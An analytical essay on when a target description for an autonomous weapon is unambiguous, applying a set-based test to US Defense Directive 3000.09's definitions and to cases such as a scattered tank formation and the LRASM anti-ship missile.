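# When a Target Description for an Autonomous Weapon Is Unambiguous

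## What a target description is and when it is unambiguous

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. Such weapons, including landmines and naval mines, are older than modern artificial intelligence. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) gives the Phalanx as perhaps the best-known example. This radar-guided gun entered service with the United States Navy in 1980 and engages incoming threats without operator input. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armed forces now typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians.

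The person who activates an autonomous weapon usually cannot know which object it will strike, or exactly when and where, but can give it a target description. A target description is everything a person gives a weapon to determine what it may strike: features such as length or engine heat, a place, a period, and any particular object the person has pointed out. A description can lead the weapon only to the things the person had in mind, or also to others, such as a school bus.

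### From a sensor reading to a strike

Engineers developed these weapons by automating one function at a time. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats an attack as a sequence of actions, which soldiers often call a kill chain. Over the years, the US military automated functions such as tracking and identifying potential targets, showing them to an operator, timing the shot and guiding the munition at the end of its flight (CNAS 2021). It eventually deployed weapons that combined automation across the whole sequence.

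Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, gives a simpler model in a 2019 paper by Richard Moyes. In this model, a sensor produces data about the surroundings and a machine analyses it. If the result meets certain conditions, the weapon applies force at that time and place without a person looking at the data first. Those conditions are the target profile, the part of a target description that the weapon stores as sensor values.

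The simplest target profile in Article 36's paper is that of an anti-personnel mine. The sensor is a pressure plate, the analysis is the compression of a spring, and the profile amounts to "weight greater than 10kg". An anti-vehicle mine works the same way but triggers at around 150 kilograms. Whoever lays an anti-personnel mine intends it for enemy soldiers, but the plate detects only pressure, so a farmer, a cow or a car will also set it off.

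A modern missile makes the same kind of comparison with far more data. Gubrud (2015), a physicist and critic of autonomous weapons, describes this process for an anti-ship missile approaching an unknown vessel. An antenna collects radar waveforms and a lens projects infrared light onto a sensor. Both signals change with the angle of view, and weather or enemy countermeasures may degrade them. Onboard computers process the signals, compare them with a database and calculate a score for how well the vessel matches. The missile attacks if the score reaches a set threshold. Throughout, it uses only numbers that somebody chose to represent an enemy cruiser, not the concept itself.

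Article 36 distinguishes two ways of using force. With an ordinary gun, artillery shell or aircraft bomb, a commander applies force to a "where and when", judging that the target is at a certain place at a certain time and sending the munition there. The target can be anything, since the weapon needs no model of it. With a mine, a missile-defence system or certain guided missiles, the commander applies force to a "what". The weapon strikes wherever and whenever its sensors detect something that fits a target profile, within some bounds of space and time. The profile replaces the commander's judgement of where the target is at a given time, and Article 36 calls it "always only an approximation of intent".

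### Five ways to describe a target

Target descriptions range from a location alone to a kind of thing alone, and most real ones combine several elements. Gubrud complained that US policy never settled whether a person may specify a target by name, type, location, physical description, allegiance or behaviour. Five kinds of description cover most cases.

Coordinates are the simplest kind of target description. A person supplies a point and perhaps a time, and the weapon strikes whatever is there. This suits bridges and bunkers, which don't move. It fails when the intended object has left, or when something else was at that point all along.

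A person can also point at an object, for instance by locking a missile's seeker (the sensor and processor with which it finds its target) onto a vehicle visible on a screen. The weapon then only has to track that object. The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it automates this "locking on" to a pre-defined target. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, likewise consider it much less troubling for a machine to track something a person has already identified than to find the target itself. The remaining danger is that the tracker switches from the chosen vehicle to the one beside it.

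A unique signature identifies one object by features that nothing else shares. Article 36 gives the example of a weapon programmed with the acoustic signatures of individual enemy ships, which few if any other objects would match. This works without anyone knowing where the ship is, but only if the recording is distinctive and the ship still sounds the same.

A bounded group is a set that a person selects as a whole without selecting each member, such as the vehicles in a particular convoy or the boats moored at a particular pier. US policy allows an operator to select a "specific target group" in this way. The description should make the group's boundary clear, including whether a fuel tanker that joins the convoy after the operator has selected it is part of the group.

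The last kind of target description is a general class, such as any tank or any radar of a certain type. The person using it has not identified a particular object and may not know whether one exists. Sari draws the legal line between sending a weapon against a target the operator has preselected and telling it to find members of a category. The law of war requires that an attack be directed at a "specific military objective". The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) reports an open dispute over how specific that objective has to be, with some arguing that a whole class of targets is specific enough. Gubrud would forbid autonomous systems to seek generic classes.

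Ranking the five from safe to dangerous is a roughly correct guide to how often each goes wrong, but it can mislead. For example, "any warship" leads to no wrong strikes in a stretch of sea that holds only enemy warships, whereas every strike on coordinates taken from an old map may be wrong.

### The test

A description is unambiguous if, as long as nothing malfunctions, it leads the weapon only to targets the person intended.

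Two sets make this exact. The intended set, *I*, contains the objects the person meant the weapon to strike. The match set, *M*, contains the objects that a weapon working to specification would accept as fitting the description. What belongs to *M* depends on the description *D*, on the sensor *s* together with its processing, on the area *A* and on the period *T*. The description is unambiguous when

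*M*(*D*, *s*, *A*, *T*) ⊆ *I*

In words, everything in the match set is also in the intended set. An object in *M* but not in *I* is a false match, and a single false match makes the description ambiguous.

A description can pass the test even if it makes the weapon overlook some intended targets, because the test only requires that everything fitting the description be an intended target. Even a description that nothing fits would pass, since the empty set is a subset of every set. A weapon using that description would never hit anything, so passing the test doesn't show that a description is useful. Article 36 notes that a narrow profile risks missing real targets whose readings don't match it closely enough, while a crude one risks striking other things. The test covers only the second risk, which is also the one that falls on bystanders.

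A description that matches several objects can also be unambiguous. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, use "ambiguity" in nearly its everyday sense, that a phrase could refer to more than one thing. They propose that an operator should have to take an unmistakable, deliberate action to select a target whenever there is ambiguity, as when the system indicates several potential targets. That makes sense if the operator wants only one of them. But if the operator wants all three tanks on the screen, a description that fits all three is unambiguous in the sense of the test.

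Enlarging the area or lengthening the period can only add objects to the match set. For example, the match set of a mine that stays live for ten years includes passers-by from all ten years. Article 36 observes that a gap between intent and performance becomes more likely to produce an unintended outcome over time and over more encounters with diverse objects.

The US directive of 2012 comes close to the test. It requires operators of certain homing munitions to follow procedures that maximise the probability that the only targets in the seeker's "acquisition basket" (roughly, the zone where it can detect something) are the intended ones. *US killer robot policy*, a 2013 article published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), quotes this passage and objects that such a munition is fully autonomous in practice after launch. Also, even the highest probability that operators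 can achieve may not be very high in a crowded harbour. Gubrud and Altmann set a firmer standard, asking for control so tight that unintended engagements are "nearly impossible".

### Three tanks and a bulldozer

Suppose a commander wants to destroy three tanks and gives a drone this description: a tracked vehicle over six metres long, in this two-kilometre square, between 14:00 and 14:20. The tanks are parked in an orchard near the northern edge of the square. In the southern half, a contractor is clearing a ditch with a tracked bulldozer that is seven metres long, including its blade.

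The intended set is the three tanks, but the match set also includes the bulldozer. The description is therefore ambiguous, even though no sensor has erred and the drone would do exactly what its makers promised.

If the drone carries one warhead and attacks the first match it meets, and each match is equally likely to come first, it has a three in four chance of hitting a tank. The description is still ambiguous, because the test is what the weapon would accept as a target, not what it happens to hit. The odds also depend on things the commander does not control. If nine bulldozers were at work in the square, the same description would give a one in four chance of hitting a tank. Article 36 makes this point about a weapon that homes in on heat from any engine. If it strikes once, its chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are nearby.

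The commander can exclude the bulldozer from the match set by changing the place, the time or the signature. The place could be cut down to the northern half of the square. If the contractor loads the bulldozer onto a lorry at 14:10 and drives off, a time window from 14:12 to 14:20 leaves only tanks. The signature could also require a turret with a long gun, provided the drone's sensor can make out a gun at that range. With a heat sensor that detects only warm blobs, this requirement would not change the match set.

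A target description can also include an exclusion, such as "tracked vehicle over six metres long, *unless* it has a blade". Article 36 is wary of such profiles. The exclusion can fail when, for example, a drone approaches a bulldozer from the rear and the vehicle's body hides the blade. Article 36 also objects on principle, because the law treats things as civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, while a list of exceptions shifts the burden so that civilians are safe only if they look like something on the list. For the test, an exclusion is one more condition, and it helps only to the extent that the sensor can detect the excluded feature.

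Any of these repairs can stop working when the situation changes. If the contractor decides to clear the northern ditch first, the smaller square fails. On a Sunday, when the bulldozer is locked in a shed outside the square, even the original wording is unambiguous. Whether a description is ambiguous therefore depends on the situation as well as the wording.

A commander who never checked the square for bulldozers may still have given an unambiguous description by luck, because the test depends on what is in the area rather than on what the commander has reason to believe is there. Anyone using the test in advance therefore needs to know what could fit the description anywhere in the area, at any moment in the period. The ICRC similarly holds that users must assess all possible strikes beforehand, across the whole area and duration, and adds that they can do so only under strict constraints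 on the weapon and its surroundings.

### What counts as a malfunction

The test contains the condition "as long as nothing malfunctions", and the meaning of that condition decides whether the test has any content.

The test only works with a narrow definition of "malfunction". If a weapon malfunctions whenever it strikes something its user did not want struck, then without malfunctions there are no wrong strikes, and every description passes, even "anything that moves". People do use the word this broadly. Gubrud comes near it when he writes that an autonomous system working as its user intended simply "hasn't malfunctioned (yet)". The broad usage is harmless there, because he is arguing that good behaviour does not make a weapon any less autonomous.

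On a stricter reading, a weapon malfunctions only when it departs from its specification. A cracked lens, a corrupted file or a stuck fin would qualify, but an error within the specified error rate would not. If the makers state that the seeker mistakes one lorry in a hundred for a tank, then a weapon that makes this error has worked as specified, and the error counts against the target description.

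The stricter reading is better, partly because it keeps the test from being empty. ICRAC's article also predicted that people will blame technical failures when autonomous weapons commit unintended atrocities, and the generous reading would make that excuse available every time. Lundgren and Wood, who work on definitions rather than blame, include the phrase "if properly functioning" in their definition of an autonomous weapon. Without it, a weapon that counts as autonomous because it "can" select targets would stop being autonomous whenever it broke down. They judge proper functioning by the design and its intended capabilities, not by what the weapon can do on a given day. The test needs a similar standard that engineers can write down before anyone fires.

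Under the strict reading, almost no description is unambiguous, because almost every real sensor has some error rate and therefore some chance of a false match. Take a seeker that wrongly accepts one civilian vehicle in a hundred, and suppose the errors are independent. With one civilian vehicle in the area, the chance of a false match is 1 per cent. With fifty it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. No description used with that seeker near civilian traffic passes the test in the absolute sense. In practice, someone has to decide how small a chance is acceptable, because the test doesn't set a threshold. Under the test, however, the risk is attributed to the choice of description and sensor for that place rather than to accident.

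The requirement that a target description be unambiguous can become empty in two ways. One is to write the specification in terms of results. If the manual states that the weapon "attacks only armoured vehicles", every strike on a bus counts as a departure from specification, not as evidence that the description is ambiguous. Article 36 describes how engineers could arrive at such a claim by testing a heat-seeking profile only on certain armoured vehicles, then telling commanders that the system targets only armoured vehicles, without checking what else sets it off. A usable specification describes which sensor readings the weapon accepts and how often the wrong objects produce them.

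A description also passes the test by definition if the commander says afterwards "I meant whatever fitted the description", because this makes the intended set equal to the match set. There is little temptation to say this about coordinates or a vehicle on a screen, where the commander plainly had something in mind, but with a general class there may have been no particular object in mind. The intended set must then be defined by a standard separate from the profile, such as "tanks belonging to the enemy", that a person could apply to each struck object by looking at the wreck.

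### Three errors behind a wrong strike

When an autonomous weapon hits the wrong thing without breaking down, the mistake may be in the target description, in how the weapon matched an object to it, or in what the person believed about the target. These mistakes can look identical from the ground, but they require different remedies.

The bulldozer matched because the target description was too loose. It is a tracked vehicle over six metres long, so even a flawless sensor would have accepted it. Only a tighter description, or using the weapon in a different place or at a different time, would help avoid this mistake.

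A wrong match is different because the object does not fit the words of the description. Suppose a twelve-metre bus is standing in the square with its wheels hidden by tall grass, and the drone's software classifies it as tracked. The sensor's measurements of the bus from that angle match the stored values. A better sensor or a required second look from another side would remove the bus from the match set. If the specification allows for this kind of mistake, the bus counts against the description just as the bulldozer does, but if the software was corrupted, the mistake is a malfunction and the test does not apply.

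A false belief about the target is an error made earlier in the process, and the standard example involves no autonomous weapon. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. CIA director George Tenet gave the US account to a congressional committee that July. He said the planners had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency. They had its street address, but used an unsuitable method to locate it on the map and chose the wrong building. The databases that should have exposed the error still listed the embassy at its former site. The Chinese government rejected this explanation. If the US account is right, the bombs worked as designed and hit the point they were given.

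Whether the coordinates pass the test depends on what the planners "intended". Gubrud raises the general puzzle that the "real target" of a shot could be the picture the weapon aims by, the objective somebody had in mind, or whoever ends up being hit. If the intended set contained the arms agency, the embassy was a false match. If it contained the building the planners had picked out, whatever that building was, the description was unambiguous, because the coordinates led to exactly that building. The second reading is more useful when a person has singled out one particular object, because it places the fault in the choice of building, which someone could have corrected. Rewording the description would not have saved the embassy. If the planners had added the outline, height and roof colour from photographs of the building they had chosen, each detail would have made the bombs more certain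 to hit it.

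## A group of vehicles chosen by an operator

An officer who picks out a column of enemy tanks on a screen has chosen a limited group of targets. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 puts a weapon sent after that column in a different category from one sent after tanks in general. The department issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. It covers how the US armed forces develop, approve and use weapons with autonomous functions, except mines.

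### Four definitions

The categories depend on who selects the target. The table compares four glossary entries in the 2012 and 2023 versions of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*.

| Term | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | Once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" | The same, but with "an operator" |
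| Semi-autonomous weapon system | Once activated, it "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected | The same, but with "an operator" |
| Target selection | The "determination" that one target, or one specific group, "is to be engaged" | The "identification" of one target, or one specific group, "for engagement" |
| Specific target group | No definition | A "discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of enemy vessels; not a general class, and not a type such as one model of tank |

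The switch from "human operator" to "operator" changes nothing, since the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. The main exceptions are human-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles. Semi-autonomous weapons, including those meant to kill people, are exempt from this review. Gubrud called this exemption a green light. He also pointed out that a semi-autonomous weapon is allowed to seek, detect, identify and prioritise potential targets, and then attack those a person selects.

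### The same seeker in both categories

Two anti-tank weapons show that hardware can matter less than whether the operator already knows where the targets are. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes a "sensor fuzed weapon" that releases several small munitions, each with its own seeker, over a group of enemy tanks. It flies too briefly to search several kilometres of ground, so whoever launches it must already know where the tanks are. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, an experimental American cruise missile, was meant to loiter over a battlefield until it found something that looked like a tank. That programme ended in 2005 amid doubts about its reliability, controllability and legality.

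Both weapons look for tanks, and Scharre and Horowitz note that a loitering weapon's sensor and algorithm need not be more sophisticated than those of an ordinary guided weapon. They classify the guided weapon as semi-autonomous because a person has already narrowed "a tank" down to "those tanks", and the loitering weapon as autonomous because nobody has done so.

Targets are often narrowed from a class to a particular group outside the weapon. In another of their examples, a fighter pilot sees a group of enemy aircraft on radar, too far off to see by eye, and launches several missiles at it. If the missiles lock on only after launch, they carry no data about the particular aircraft the pilot chose, only a class of target, a place and a time. Each one flies to a point in space, switches on its seeker and looks for anything that meets its parameters.

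This closely fits the test for an unambiguous description. The pilot's intended set is the group on the radar, and the match set is whatever suitable aircraft are in front of the seeker when it switches on. The pilot has to aim and time the shot so that the match set stays inside the intended set. With a long enough flight or a wide enough field of view, the same missile with the same target profile would be searching for aircraft in general. The line between the two categories therefore depends on how precisely a person has described the target, counting place and time as part of the description.

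Operating rules can also determine whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Noah Tan gives an example in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026). The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can apparently carry out a whole mission alone, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision on each target. If so, the military uses a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

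### What counts as selecting

If a person's selection separates the categories, someone needs to explain what selecting involves. Gubrud and Altmann complained in 2013 that defining target selection as a "determination" did not clarify this in practice. They asked whether the operator has to move a cursor over the target's image, or whether saying "Go" is enough when only one group is in view. They also asked whether a conscious decision could be enough with a brain-computer interface.

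Two years later, Gubrud added that nothing in the 2012 definitions prevents a person from selecting the target before the weapon starts searching, so the weapon can go on what he calls a hunting mission for a target that has, officially, already been selected. In December 2013 he asked officials whether the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which can search for an enemy fleet and pick out one ship while out of contact with any person, was an autonomous weapon. They did not answer. A *New York Times* reporter later confirmed that the Pentagon classified it as semi-autonomous, which left Gubrud unsure what the missile would have to do to count as fully autonomous.

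He added that if it is enough for a human to nominate the target, even the killer robot in the film *The Terminator* might qualify as semi-autonomous, provided its orders did not come from a computer.

The Pentagon could easily answer the cursor question by specifying a button and a record of who pressed it, but this would not answer the Terminator objection. A person can press a button marked "the enemy commander" and leave the machine to work out who that is and where to find them. The person has then selected a target, even though the machine has done almost all of the work of picking someone out.

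Gubrud's own solution is to drop the distinction. He would call any weapon autonomous if it operates without further human intervention, and then list the kinds that a treaty should permit anyway. That line is much easier to draw, but he accepts that it makes many ordinary homing missiles autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz reject it for that reason. If homing in on a target counts as selecting it, they argue, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War and the debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud replied that the concern is about future weapons.

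### Scharre and Horowitz's definition

Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, so his attempt to repair it deserves some weight. He and Horowitz proposed defining a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups "that a human has decided are to be engaged". They defined an autonomous weapon as one intended to choose and attack targets in cases "where a human has not decided those specific targets are to be engaged".

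They gave two reasons for the new wording. It spells out what it means for a weapon to select targets "on its own", and it uses the word "decision" only for people, which avoids arguments about machine intelligence and free will.

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if it *can* select targets, but semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can select targets but is under strict orders not to fits both definitions. Scharre and Horowitz fix this mismatch by making both definitions depend on intention. However, nobody can inspect an intention, and Gubrud and Altmann had already warned that converting a semi-autonomous weapon to full autonomy might take no more than a software switch. In 2023 the Department of Defense dealt with the overlap differently. It kept both "can" and "is intended to", but exempted a semi-autonomous weapon from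 senior review only if it has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously.

Gubrud's view that the new definition differs little from the old one seems too harsh. The phrase "those specific targets" excludes a person who launches a weapon at a general class of targets over a wide area. Scharre and Horowitz say that such a person has not decided which specific targets the weapon will engage. A robot sent to kill "enemy soldiers" would be autonomous under their definition.

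But the Terminator objection still applies in another form. In the film, the robot has its target's name, Sarah Connor, but can't tell which woman of that name is the target, so it starts killing the Sarah Connors listed in a Los Angeles telephone directory. If a human commander had decided on one specific woman and sent the robot to kill her, it would count as semi-autonomous under the reworded definition, even though the match set contains every Sarah Connor in the directory.

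The definition therefore covers what the person decided, but not whether the description conveys that decision to the weapon. Scharre and Horowitz address this elsewhere in their paper, where they explain that users confine a homing missile in time and space so that only the desired target is in view when the seeker switches on. Their examples depend mainly on that condition, and it would have been better to include it in the definition.

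### These tanks or any tank

Both the directive and its critics rely on the word "intended", which can mean two things when the target is a group.

Suppose an officer sees nine enemy tanks on a road that leads to a bridge and orders drones to destroy "the tanks near the road". The drones instead find and destroy nine other enemy tanks that nobody knew about, in a farmyard close by. If the officer wanted to keep the column away from the bridge, the attack has failed completely, but if the aim was to leave the enemy with fewer tanks, it has succeeded. The officer could have given the same order and entered the same settings with either aim.

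The first officer has a particular intention, and the intended set is a list of nine vehicles:

*I* = {*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*₉}

The second has a general intention, and the intended set is whatever meets a condition:

*I* = {*x* : *x* is an enemy tank in area *A* during period *T*}

If the officer's intention is general, every correct match is an intended target, so the only possible false matches are misidentified objects, such as a bus or one of the officer's own tanks. With a perfect sensor, the description "enemy tank" would pass the test trivially, however large the area and however little the officer knew about what was in it. Defining the intended set by a standard separate from the target profile excludes the bus but still includes the farmyard tanks.

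The difference matters even when every tank in the area belongs to the enemy. The officer who looked at the road could see whether any civilians were beside it, but nobody looked at the farmyard, where a family may have been sheltering in the barn.

The reason for an order does not settle whether the officer means particular vehicles or any that fit the description, because an officer may choose nine vehicles purely because they are tanks and still mean only those nine. A better test is to ask the officer whether the order would stand if the nine tanks drove off and nine others took their place. An officer who says yes means any tank that fits the description. It is best to ask before launch, because after a strike on the wrong tanks everyone will have a motive to say the order covered any tank.

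The directive's definition of an unintended engagement makes that convenience possible. It covers strikes on anyone or anything that the commander or operator "did not intend to be the targets of U.S. military operations". In a war against an army with tanks, an officer could argue that all of its tanks are intended targets, and therefore that the farmyard strike was not an unintended engagement.

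### What the word "particular" settles

The 2023 definition of "specific target group" seems designed to exclude general intentions from the semi-autonomous category. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, his notes on the new directive, Scharre (2023) writes that the term had caused considerable confusion while it was undefined. He considers the definition the directive's most significant clarification because it affects what counts as an autonomous weapon.

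Under the definition, an officer who means any tank of a certain model has not selected a specific target group, so a weapon that can carry out that order is autonomous and, unless an exception applies, needs senior review. The word "particular" does not exclude the model by itself, because the definition uses it for both a particular formation of tanks, which counts as a group, and a particular model of tank, which does not. The definition's explicit statement that a class or type isn't a group excludes the model.

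A group can be hard to distinguish from a class with a boundary around it. "The tanks in that valley" might refer to nine vehicles that a scout has counted, or to whatever tanks enter the valley in the next hour, in which case the weapon works like a minefield. Tan infers from the examples that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, but finds no clear indication of how tightly bounded a group has to be. The definition also leaves open whether a group keeps the same members over time.

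The new definition of target selection may have made the boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons slightly less clear. In 2012 selection was a "determination", which sounds like a decision. Since 2023 it has been an "identification", and the directive lets semi-autonomous weapons automate "identifying potential targets". The boundary now depends on the difference between identifying a potential target and identifying a target for engagement. That difference is clear enough when a drone shows an operator six vehicles and the operator picks two, but much less clear when the drone loses sight of those two and must re-identify them among the vehicles now in view. Gubrud had proposed a rule that an accountable operator must act whenever somebody has to decide whether sensor data show a previously selected target or a new one.

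*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to issue another update to the directive and called for a review every year after that. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so there is no new public wording on target groups. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) lists milestones that officials set on 30 November for a new command to unite the military's drone efforts, and a new directive is not among them.

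The Pentagon may have finished the revision without announcing it. In April 2026 it quietly approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what US forces fire at. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June, quotes the doctrine as saying that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". For now, the 2023 definition is the latest one outsiders can apply to a case.

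### A formation that scatters

Tan describes a difficult case in which aerial reconnaissance detects a particular formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to strike it. The formation seems to be a specific target group at launch, but the tanks have split up to look for cover by the time the swarm arrives. Tan asks whether the swarm may then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even if it stays within its assigned area.

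The trouble arises partly because a formation is both a set of vehicles and an arrangement of them, and scattering ends only the arrangement. The directive's examples are a flight, a formation and a flotilla, which an observer can recognise as groups because their members keep together. A group that has scattered is hardly "discrete" any more.

To apply the test, suppose the reconnaissance aircraft saw nine tanks at 10:00, and the swarm begins its attack at 10:30 with the description "a tank, within one kilometre of this stretch of road, before 10:40". If the swarm could have struck at 10:00, the match set would have been exactly those nine tanks. By 10:30, six of them are hiding in woods beside the road, three have driven away, and two tanks from another enemy unit have pulled into the same woods.

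The match set now contains eight tanks: six of the original nine and two new ones. If the commander meant the original nine, the two new tanks are false matches and the description has become ambiguous, although its wording has not changed and every sensor works. If the commander meant any enemy tank near the road, all eight are intended and the description is unambiguous. If one of the new tanks were from the commander's own side and the drones could not distinguish it from an enemy tank, the description would be ambiguous in both cases.

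If the commander had good evidence that no other tank could reach the woods by 10:40, the description would still pick out only members of the original formation, so scattering alone doesn't make it ambiguous. Tan suggests that searching for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice. That is right when other tanks may be nearby, but it seems too strict when there are none.

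The commander could widen the search area in the description to include the three tanks that left, but a tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour can be 15 kilometres away after half an hour, and the larger circle may include many more vehicles. A description that instead requires nine tanks in a column would pass the test, but the drones would find no match in the woods and destroy nothing.

The swarm could still identify the tanks the operator chose if a reconnaissance drone kept all of them in view from 10:00 onwards and passed their positions to the swarm. It could also recognise each tank by a signature that no other tank shares. Scharre and Horowitz expected in 2015 that more sophisticated weapons might be able to recognise a specific tank this way, but that would help here only if somebody had recorded the signatures before the formation broke up.

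The directive contains some safeguards for a mission that goes off plan. The Department of Defense's 2012 version required only that weapons complete their engagements within a period consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions, or else stop or ask for further input. The 2023 version adds a geographic area. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without limits in time and space. These limits would not stop the swarm from striking the two newcomers, because it would do so inside the assigned area and before 10:40. The 2023 version also mentions other "environmental and operational constraints", so a commander could require the drones to turn back if the formation has broken up.

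The older version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that a drone with a poor or broken radio link would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The newer version drops this rule, although its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies much the same limit. Even under the old rule, the drones would have had to tell the six selected tanks from the two newcomers, which they could not do with a description that fits all eight.

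If the link still works, the simplest remedy is for the commander to look again. A drone over the woods sends back a picture at 10:28, and the commander sees eight tanks, checks for civilians nearby and marks all eight. The new tanks are now part of the intended set because a person has added them. If no picture arrives and the commander lets the attack go ahead, the order becomes an order to destroy any tank in the woods.

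## A ship that moves while the missile is in flight

A warship at 30 knots, about 56 kilometres an hour, moves nearly twice as fast as the tanks that scattered before the drones arrived. Crews often fire anti-ship missiles from beyond the horizon, using the ship's last known position. By the time the missile arrives, the ship has moved, and the missile has to find it by type among any other ships nearby.

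### From a last known position to a strike

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, an American weapon from the 1980s, used a simple form of the procedure. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes how the crew fired the missile along a bearing towards an enemy ship, using an estimate of the ship's distance. If the missile reached the end of that leg without detecting a target, it began a radar search of the area that the ship could have reached at top speed since launch. The US Navy never used this missile in combat and has since retired it.

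Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, adds that the American military restricted such searching weapons in two ways. The weapons compare whatever they detect with a library of approved targets and attack only what is in it, and they search only an assigned area for an authorised time.

The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which the Pentagon classes as semi-autonomous, does the same job with better sensors. *Air Force Discloses B-2 Can Launch Stealth Anti-Ship Missiles In Surprise Announcement* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) describes its flight. Satellite and inertial navigation take the missile to a designated area. On the way, a receiver picks up radio emissions from enemy defences, which the missile uses to avoid those defences and to help detect possible targets. Once it arrives, it switches to an infrared camera in its nose. Software sorts the ships in view by comparing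 them with a stored threat library, which also helps steer the missile to the most vulnerable part of the hull. The missile can receive threat updates by data link during the flight, and several missiles can coordinate an attack.

Lockheed Martin built the missile to destroy "specific targets within groups of ships" while depending less on reconnaissance, network links and GPS, according to Aerotech News & Review's *Lockheed Martin awarded fourth, fifth production lots for long-range anti-ship missiles* (2021). ADBR, an Australian defence magazine, reports in *LRASM achieves EOC on USN F/A-18E/F* that a ship recognition database lets the missile tell enemy vessels from friendly or non-combatant ones. These public accounts don't specify which features the database stores or how close a match must be.

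### In service, with little public evidence of how well it discriminates

The missile entered service in December 2018 on the B-1B bomber and later on the Navy's F/A-18E/F fighter. In June 2026 a B-2 stealth bomber fired one at a decommissioned amphibious ship, the former USS *Juneau*, during a Pacific exercise. Eurasia Review's *U.S. Navy Plans Ship-Killing Missiles For B-52 Fleet* reports that in October the Navy announced work to fit the missile to the B-52, and gives its range as more than 200 nautical miles. Production is also growing. Naval Today's *BAE Systems completes RF sensor deliveries for LRASM* (2026) reports that the supplier of the missile's radio-frequency sensor has finished its latest batch and is under contract for more through 2028.

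A new version, called C-3, is due to have a longer range, an improved threat library and a data link that works beyond the line of sight. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Completes First Phase of LRASM F-35C Flight Science Program* (2026) reports that its first operational use was scheduled for July to September 2026. As of early December, the Navy does not appear to have announced that it met that date.

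The best public evidence on performance is thin. *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1*, a report on the 2024 fiscal year by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office (DOT&E), covers version 1.1 of the missile, which the Navy put into service in November 2023, eight months before dedicated operational testing began. In March 2024 the Navy fired four of these missiles together at a moving target at sea. The testers concluded that the missile can hit its target under "benign conditions", but that they had too little data to judge its effectiveness in combat. Simulations covered more realistic conditions, and the office asked for live tests with more realistic threats, partly to check the simulations. It planned to put its full assessment in a classified report. Hitting a target on a test range is also weak evidence of how often the missile would accept the wrong ship in a crowded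 strait, and that error rate is needed to judge whether a target description is unambiguous.

### Why the missile can't wait for certainty

Gubrud argues that that number can't be zero, using the LRASM as his main example. Its designers can require a high match score before it attacks, but if they required complete certainty, the missile would never hit anything.

The scores of different ships overlap. Suppose an enemy cruiser usually scores about 90 out of 100, but only 78 when the missile approaches it from behind in heavy rain. A cruise liner usually scores 30, but from one angle, with its upper decks hidden by cloud, it scores 80. A threshold of 75 accepts both ships. A threshold of 85 rejects the liner, but it also rejects the cruiser when the missile approaches from behind in heavy rain. No threshold accepts the cruiser every time without sometimes accepting the liner. A better sensor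 would separate the scores further, but the designers would still have to choose how many missed cruisers to tolerate for each liner spared.

A navy at war has a reason to lower the threshold, because the two errors affect it differently. An enemy cruiser that the missile fails to attack may sink one of the navy's own ships the next day, while most of the people killed on a liner would be strangers to the officers who chose the setting. Because such settings are secret, outsiders would probably not know if a navy had lowered the threshold.

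Gubrud is right that a usable threshold leaves some chance of a false match with some ship, somewhere, but this doesn't show that such a ship is in the search area. Work gives the example of the American CAPTOR mine, which sat in deep water, ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when its sonar detected a hostile submarine. Its recognition of submarines can't have been perfect either, but there were no civilian vessels at that depth, and allied submarine crews knew where the minefields were and kept out.

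The argument also doesn't by itself justify Gubrud's proposal to ban the LRASM outright. He acknowledges that human gunners also fire without being certain, and his case for a ban rests mostly on stopping an arms race. But the argument does mean that no library of ships, however good, could make a description unambiguous everywhere the missile is sent.

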